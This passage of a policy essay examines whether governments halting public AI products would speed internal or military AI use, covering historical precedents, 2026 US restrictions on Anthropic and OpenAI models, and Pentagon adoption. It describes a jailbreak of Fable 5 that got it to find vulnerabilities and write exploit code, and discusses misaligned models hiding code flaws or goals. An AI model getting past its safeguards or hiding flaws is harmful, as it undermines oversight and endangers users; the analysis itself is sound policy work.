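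In January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American government stopped the sale of new cars, and by late February manufacturers had stopped building them for civilians. The government wanted the carmakers' factories, workers, steel and rubber for the war. The figures for passenger cars and military aircraft show how completely production shifted.

| Year | Passenger cars built | Military aircraft built |
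|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3.8 million | about 19,000 |
| 1942 | 223,000 | about 48,000 |
| 1943 | 139 | about 86,000 |
| 1944 | 610 | about 96,000 |

The ban explains only part of the rise in aircraft production, since established aircraft makers expanded too. But Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan built more than 8,000 bombers, about one an hour at its peak. The government replaced lost sales with its own orders, so manufacturers had no financial reason to slow down. This is the closest precedent for a halt that moves resources from public products to state use, though in this case the government intended the transfer.

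AI chips would be switched from public to internal use much faster than car factories were converted to war production. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached its peak rate only in 1944, while a chip serving customers could run an internal agent the same day. A better AI model could also get more research out of the same chips. Bombers did not help to design later bombers or the factories that built them, so output depended on how many workers and machines the country could add. When the war ended, manufacturers went back to making cars within months, because they had not spent the war developing a product that could replace cars.

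**Atomic energy.** The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, control over fissile material and the facilities that produced it. Companies could not own reactors until Congress rewrote the Act in August 1954. During this ban, the US government increased its stockpile from 9 nuclear weapons in 1946 to about 1,700 in 1954. The stockpile kept growing after private reactors became legal and passed 18,000 in 1960, so the ban did not cause the build-up.

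The Commission's history also bears on whether a civilian authority can stop a military programme. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners agreed with them. President Harry Truman nevertheless ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and the United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. A board with authority from Congress would have been harder to overrule than the Commission was. But Truman's decision was strategic, and *Safety Features* would leave strategic decisions outside its board's control.

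Aschenbrenner cites civilian nuclear power and the Boeing 707, which used technology from military bombers, as evidence that public benefits follow state development. Those benefits did follow, but slowly, with the 707 entering service in 1958 and the first full-scale private nuclear plant starting up in 1960. The delay was tolerable because a stored bomb does nothing until someone orders its use, and human scientists needed years to develop each new generation. More than seven years passed between the first atomic test and the first thermonuclear one. An AI model in internal use is already acting, and it may be helping to build its successor before officials have decided whether to allow it.

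### Controls that failed or backfired

American rules on encryption show that a government may be unable to keep a product closed. For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found the right one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. American companies complained that foreign customers would buy stronger products elsewhere, and activists got round the rules by exporting source code in printed books.

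In May 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court held that the export controls on encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, before a new ruling. For several years the controls had weakened the encryption that foreign customers could buy, but they did not slow the government's own use, since intelligence agencies and armed forces used their own classified ciphers throughout.

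Commerce and the courts might weaken a ban on public AI in the same way, especially if foreign companies kept selling. The comparison with encryption works best for models whose weights are already public, since anyone can copy them. It works less well for a frontier model that has never left its developer. A skilled programmer could turn the published mathematics behind strong encryption into software at home, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips. Encryption also did not improve itself during the legal dispute, whereas AI that does research might. Nine years of litigation and lobbying would therefore be a very long time for a government to have the only access to such AI.

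Satellite exports offer better evidence that closing products can slow the state. In March 1999 commercial communications satellites moved onto the State Department's list of munitions, after a scandal over technical help that two American companies had given China following failed rocket launches. Foreign buyers faced delays and uncertainty even for ordinary parts. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, marketed satellites that it said contained no American components subject to these controls. American manufacturers lost a large part of the world market over the following decade, though a slump in orders and stronger European competition also contributed.

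The controls also hurt the smaller American companies that made components, many of which supplied the armed forces. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments recommended easing the controls, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list in November 2014.

Armed forces depend on AI developers and chipmakers that need commercial customers. If closing public products cut off those customers' money and the state did not replace it, government use would eventually suffer. But an AI developer might keep its research advantage for a year or more after the closure. If its internal models could do most of the research by then, the shortage of money would come too late to prevent the use that most worries Aschenbrenner's critics.

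## What did the United States restrict in 2026, and what kept running?

In 2026 the United States government began to decide who could use some of the newest AI models, though it did not nationalize any AI developer. In June and July it held up public access to one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each for about two to three weeks. During the same months, both companies agreed to give officials earlier access to their models. Research inside the companies seems to have continued, although one order cut off some of Anthropic's own employees.

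Three of Anthropic's models have similar names, and some published accounts confuse them. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April but never released it to the public. It released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A legal overview on Mondaq (2026) wrongly dates the release of Mythos 5 to April. The government's June restrictions applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but not to Mythos Preview.

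### The executive order and its disclaimer

The administration first drafted a stricter order than the one President Trump signed. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) writes that the White House pulled that draft on May 21, after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese models. The draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, cut the period to 30 days. Rivalry with China shortened the wait in this case, which is some evidence against the idea that it pushes a government to close public products.

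The 30 days end when other trusted partners get the model, and the Federal Register text does not limit how long they may then have it to themselves. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month. Just Security points out that the government and a developer might never release a model broadly, and might instead keep it among partners they had chosen together.

The order's disclaimer about mandatory licences, in section 3(c), covers the development of AI models as well as their release, so officials cannot use this part of the order to limit a company's internal research. But the disclaimer only stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section. It leaves their powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

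The administration presented the order mainly as a cybersecurity measure. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A government that holds both views has reason to get a model to its own defenders quickly while keeping it from others.

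The leading developers welcomed the order. Lawfare reports that OpenAI said within days that it would comply. Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

### The directive on Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on public sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic would need a Commerce Department licence to give a foreigner access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

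The directive did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The Mondaq overview notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, presumably to comply with such orders. If a similar order came now, the company might be able to block only foreigners.

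Lutnick probably relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms exporting chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers, but had never used one to bar all foreigners from an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that Lutnick was applying laws about transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model, and that this raised legal questions. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, challenged the directive in court.

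Officials gave more than one reason for the directive. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. It understood the real concern to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* mentions another concern, that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. If so, the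 group may well have accessed Mythos Preview rather than Mythos 5, which partners had had for only three days.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself in response to a report that embarrassed it, but other researchers can check them fairly easily. If the results are right, attackers could still use other models to do nearly everything Amazon had shown after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Lutnick's worry about foreign intelligence services is a separate matter, because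 they might want the underlying model for quite different work.

During the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick's letter linked the decision to promises from Anthropic, including a promise to look for security risks and deal with them.

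The measure took a product from the public for 18 days and ended with Anthropic promising the government earlier access and more computing power. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated agencies would get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic would assign staff to work with the government's evaluators, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The offer concerns testing and security research, so it is not evidence that armed forces used the model more.

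### Foreign staff inside Anthropic

The directive affected Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic's statement of June 12 lists "foreign national Anthropic employees" among the people who had to lose access. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a *deemed export*. A researcher in San Francisco with a Canadian passport therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Toronto did.

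Lutnick's second letter, of June 26, confirms that the first covered Anthropic's foreign staff. In the passage that Axios quotes, he drops the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", who would not otherwise have needed an exemption. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the same exemption, but it puts the two letters one week apart, although their dates are two weeks apart. The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until June 30, but the two models are the same underneath, so foreign staff were without the underlying model only for the 14 days between the letters.

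It is not known whether Anthropic's American employees kept using the models for research during those two weeks. Anthropic wrote that it was removing access "for all users", which could mean only customers or employees as well. Some staff must have been able to run Fable 5, because the company tested it against Amazon's report and built a new classifier for it. So safety work continued, but this gives little indication of whether agents kept writing code and running experiments.

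A rough calculation gives an idea of what the order could have cost in research:

*days lost = share of staff affected × share of their output lost × days without the model*.

If a third of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals and losing the model halved their output, the company would have lost a little over two days of research (1/3 × 1/2 × 14 days). If American staff had lost the model too, it would have lost a week. Both shares are guesses. The real loss may have been smaller, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and foreign employees could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which staff had used since February. It may also have been larger, because some researchers had to spend the time on the classifier and on talks with the government, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily.

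Anthropic's next model is better evidence that research continued. METR's autumn study of the company described an unreleased model that finished training in July. Training a frontier model usually takes months, so this one was very probably in training while Fable 5 was off the market. The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and apparently did not apply to a successor that nobody outside the company had used.

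The 18-day suspension is not a good test of whether halting public products speeds up research. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's older models, which also run on the company's chips, so the suspension may have freed little computing power. It is also not known what Anthropic did with any idle chips. A year-long halt of every public model would be very different.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

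OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, to everyone on June 26, but the government asked it not to. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from the White House's science and technology policy office and its national cyber director's office, which wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch. OpenAI instead gave about 20 partners access on launch day.

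Accounts differ on how much say the government had over those partners. In a memo to staff, which Quartz quotes, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In a milder public announcement, OpenAI said it had started with a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their participation with the government. Sharing the names would not by itself give the government a veto over them. The memo is probably the better guide, because Altman was explaining an unwelcome change to his own employees. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes approval of each customer, and adds that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing so severe.

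OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said publicly that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Its reason, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, was that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible.

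On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission to launch the model broadly. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the companies. The official said the June order barred mandatory licensing.

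The official may be right about the law. OpenAI had received a request rather than a letter threatening penalties, and it describes its cooperation as voluntary. But the request came less than two weeks after its rival Anthropic had lost its best product in a single evening, and OpenAI could reasonably expect trouble if it refused. Fear of a directive can't fully explain its cooperation, because it had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic received its letter. Either way, the public waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

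Officials saw GPT-5.6 much earlier than the public did. OpenAI had been previewing it with the government for about a month before June 26, partly in meetings at the White House. These previews may have been demonstrations more than hands-on use, and it is not known whether any agency used the model in its work. No account of the request mentions a limit on OpenAI's own staff, and the delay evidently did not keep the company from developing and using a more capable system. By July 11, three days after Axios reported the green light, OpenAI was running one, still unreleased, in the internal test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face.

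### Who chooses the partners

The return of Mythos 5 followed the same pattern as the launch of GPT-5.6 and began on the same day. Lutnick's letter of June 26 let Anthropic restore the model to the organisations listed in an annex, which numbered more than 100 companies and institutions according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. The Washington Examiner's headline includes agencies among the recipients, which suggests that parts of the government had also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The directive did not restrict Mythos Preview, which was probably the model the National Security Agency was reportedly using in early June, since Mythos 5 was not yet out.

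In mid-July, the news channel CNBC reported that government approval had become a general rule for such partner lists. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was using a programme called Gold Eagle to dictate who could use new frontier models. The companies had previously chosen the users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House responded that participation was voluntary.

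The June 2 order already allowed developers to choose trusted partners with the government, so the disagreement is about whether a company may include a partner that officials reject. CNBC's two sources were anonymous, but Lutnick's annex and Altman's memo both support their account. In those two cases, at least, the government decided which customers got access.

The table sets out what is known about each event.

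| Event in 2026 | Was public release slowed? | Did the developer's own research use continue? | Did government access continue or grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2: Executive Order 14409 | Possibly, where a developer agrees to give early access | Yes, the order set no limit on it | Grew, by agreement |
| June 12: directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days | In part: foreign staff lost both models, and training of a successor probably continued; not known for American staff | Government testing of safeguards continued; other use of Mythos 5 not known |
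| June 26: Mythos 5 returns to approved partners | Yes, Fable 5 was still unavailable | Foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again; otherwise not known | Agencies reportedly among the recipients |
| June 26 to July 8: limited release of GPT-5.6 | Yes, by at least 12 days | Not known for these days; a stronger system was in internal use by July 11 | Officials had previewed the model for a month; agencies' own use not known |
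| June 30: Commerce lifts the controls | No, Fable 5 returned the next day | Yes, foreign staff could use both models again | Grew, with promises of earlier access and computing power |
| July 17: report on approval of partner lists | Not known | Not known | Control over partners grew; agencies' own use not known |
| August: officials finish the framework without publishing it | Not known | Not known | Not known |

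The pattern fits the prediction that a state would slow public products before internal research, but two interruptions of a few weeks cannot show what a government would do in a closure lasting years. The evidence in the research use column is the weakest, because companies announce when customers lose a model but rarely have to disclose what their own staff are running.

### A framework that nobody has published

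The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The order had called for only the test of models' cyber abilities to be classified. Secrecy makes sense for the test, since attackers could learn from it which abilities the government fears most, but it is harder to justify for rules that developers must rely on.

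The secrecy also affected developers unequally. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Open-source developers particularly need to know the rules because they cannot withdraw published weights the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

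The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that companies needed permission in practice although no law required it.

Conner had made the full case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the measures together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The executive branch sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets the model early and influences when the public may have it. Other companies can see from the export controls on Anthropic what could happen if they refuse. He writes that Congress never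 authorised any of this and that outsiders cannot check how officials use their discretion.

Conner also describes how a president could abuse such a system. An administration might accept one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while releasing a competitor's. It could also secretly demand changes to what a model may say as a condition of release. He does not claim that any of this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Some people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken that suspicion, though the government sent OpenAI a request rather than an order like the one it gave Anthropic.

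The licensing argument has come from a think tank on the right as well as from the administration's political opponents. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cited both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Members of Congress attacked an "ad-hoc" strategy, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

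The administration's best defence is how little it has delayed. Both models reached the public within weeks, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later version on general sale at a lower price than Fable 5.1. A system meant to keep AI from the public would not have produced these results. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked over those two weeks to keep America in the lead while safeguarding its security. But a government can have a lot of control and rarely use it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose licences if circumstances changed, and developers have to take that into account when they plan a launch.

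Other critics want the government to have more formal power. Just Security published an argument that the June order's main flaw is that review is voluntary, so it cannot bind a developer who would rather not take part. Anthropic holds that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and objects that the June directive did not follow such a process. Conner would also let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Most of these critics agree that a government may sometimes need to stop a release, but they object to a power that has no published rules.

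The dispute has been almost entirely about release rather than what a company may do with a model while it waits for approval. Congress may take up both questions in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's decisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear on December 1 what form their AI policy would take. One bill under revision, the FRONTIER Act, would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. On December 3, administration officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord and agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

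## How fast are armed forces and intelligence agencies adopting AI agents?

In June 2026, while the Commerce Department was keeping Fable 5 from the public, the American armed forces were under orders to adopt new models as fast as possible. The orders came from a January Pentagon strategy and a memorandum that President Trump issued a week before the Fable 5 directive. Use has grown more slowly than either document requires. By autumn, a specialist team was building AI agents for Army units, but an official elsewhere in the Pentagon still could not connect a model to a work inbox.

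### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a January 9 memorandum. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces to become "AI-first", starting with seven projects. Each project has a single leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration.

One of the seven projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The public text does not specify which steps a person must still take. Another project, the GenAI.mil platform, offers commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel.

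Much of the strategy is about removing delay. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and an office that refuses a request for data from the department's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Future funding for AI tools depends mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions, and exercises that make little use of AI may lose funding. These funding rules give units a reason to use agents even where the benefit is doubtful.

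Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, so he may mean agreement among offices or a match between a model's goals and what people intend. If he means the latter, he is accepting the risk of a model with unintended goals, which is where AI takeover scenarios begin. Either way, an official who is unsure about a new system knows to favor moving fast.

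### What a halt would do to the 30-day rule

The strategy directs the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the armed forces to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. The 30-day period would not start if a government halted public release.

Suppose a developer's staff use each new model for three months before its release. Under the rule, the armed forces get it within four months of the staff. If the government then stops releases for a year without changing the rule, by the end of that year the newest model that suppliers have to deliver will be one the staff started using 15 months earlier. The armed forces could still build more agents on that model, but they would fall further behind the developer every month.

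If the Pentagon instead counted the 30 days from the start of internal use, the armed forces would get each new model three months sooner than they did before the halt, because the public would no longer get it first.

The strategy limits how long the armed forces may wait to adopt a model after its release, but it doesn't stop them from adopting one earlier, or one that is never released to the public. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly already using Mythos Preview. The Pentagon would probably change the deadline, and a new secretary's memorandum would be enough to do so.

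When developers prepare a public product, they write documentation, fix faults and find the computing power to run the model reliably. The armed forces benefit from this work. If public products stopped, the government would have to pay for the work itself or accept less finished models, so military adoption might slow for some months even under a new rule.

### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) further weakens the link between public release and adoption by military and intelligence agencies. It directs these agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and it does not tie this instruction to a release date. It also gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing to close the capability gap between the public and national security staff. This implies that the public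 has more capable models, so a halt on public products could close the gap without giving any official a better model.

The memorandum also calls for officials to plan secure data centres for national security work, if Congress provides the money. Agencies could run large numbers of agents there without competing with commercial customers for chips.

Another provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or degrade an AI system on which personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since people could die if a supplier switched off a tool during an operation. But the provision also weakens a safeguard, the developer's ability to withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June when it took Fable 5 offline within hours. If a developer found that a model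 in military use had hidden goals, it might have to persuade officials before it could withdraw the model.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct them. It forbids unlawful surveillance, holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties and orders agencies to develop common testing methods. It also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI.

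Much therefore depends on the documents that replace the old guidance. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy and a classified annex, and gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The update was due on September 3, but there was no public sign of it by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), warned that the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

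Outside observers disagree about the memorandum's direction. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and the executive order of June 2 as a turn towards caution after a year of leaving developers largely alone. This reading fits the executive order better than the memorandum. The order gives officials time to examine a model before others get it, while the memorandum directs the government's own users to move quickly. The same president signed both within four days, which is the clearest official sign that a state can slow the release of AI models while speeding up its own use of them.

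### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 it asked Anthropic to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". The department's strategy from that month also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts with every AI supplier. Under these terms, AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, rather than a higher one written for AI (Defense One, 2026).

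Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that is true, the exclusions would have restricted the armed forces little, and the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits. A promise to obey the law also leaves the Pentagon free to change its own policies, including the weapons directive, whereas a contract term would have bound it until both sides agreed to a change.

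On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The government also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to sabotage or spying, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. Hegseth issued the formal determination on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

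In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim." The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a military system. Lin found that the supply chain risk designation did not meet that law's requirements and was also unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

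The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, from 2018, covers risks from "any person", and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as requiring malice. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

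On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation.

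The Pentagon moved classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of this work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data and finding targets, had moved months earlier. Michael added that the system's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had every reason to present the move as a success, but losing the one supplier on which he says the Pentagon had relied seems to have set it back by months rather than years.

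### A state that wants fewer limits

The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting a supplier of essential AI keep control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping this control because commanders cannot then be sure what the system will do. Most democracies leave decisions about how to fight to elected officials and the law rather than to company executives. A refusal during an operation could also kill people.

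But how a model will behave is uncertain for other models as well as Claude. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", which describes ChatGPT and Grok equally well, and the Pentagon moved its classified work to both. The appeals court itself found that Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term prompted the designation. Hegseth had announced the general policy in January, in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

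Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage developers from building safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* says they also warned that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI, and pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos. The NSA's reported use of Mythos in June, three months after the designation, suggests that the government will use a model it badly wants despite a dispute with the supplier.

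The dispute is good evidence of how this administration treats limits on its own use of AI. It removed the supplier that insisted on them and continued the work with others. A private developer's refusal slows a government only until a rival accepts the job, but it makes the disagreement public and brings it before judges. Under full nationalization, no outside supplier could refuse, and officials could have the model retrained if it declined an order. Stix and colleagues worry that obedient AI would remove the protection that reluctant soldiers give against a coup. A government that treats a model's refusals as a supply risk is unlikely to choose to preserve that protection.

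### Office work

Most of the measurable adoption is for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on August 31, but a dispute kept Claude off the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The three available models can handle sensitive but unclassified information. The platform is intended for three million people, but that figure does not show how many actually use it.

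Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent his team had built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reports. He said another agent cut the time for an incident report during the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick was describing his own team's work, and the figures don't measure errors. His team also chose tasks that suited an agent, so the figures are a poor guide to how much time agents would save elsewhere in the department.

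An unnamed official whom Vincent interviewed in September gave a very different account. The official pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official cannot build agents or connect the model to email, and other software cannot call the platform. Hetrick's specialists evidently have tools that this official lacks. A halt on public products would leave people in the official's position with only the worse assistant.

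Office work is the least like the uses of AI that people worry about in takeover scenarios, but some of it gives models influence over important systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial in which AI will help manage the classification of military information. Mistakes could expose secrets or hide information that Congress and the public are entitled to know. Using AI to write software is even closer to takeover scenarios, because a misaligned model could hide a flaw in code that the armed forces depend on.

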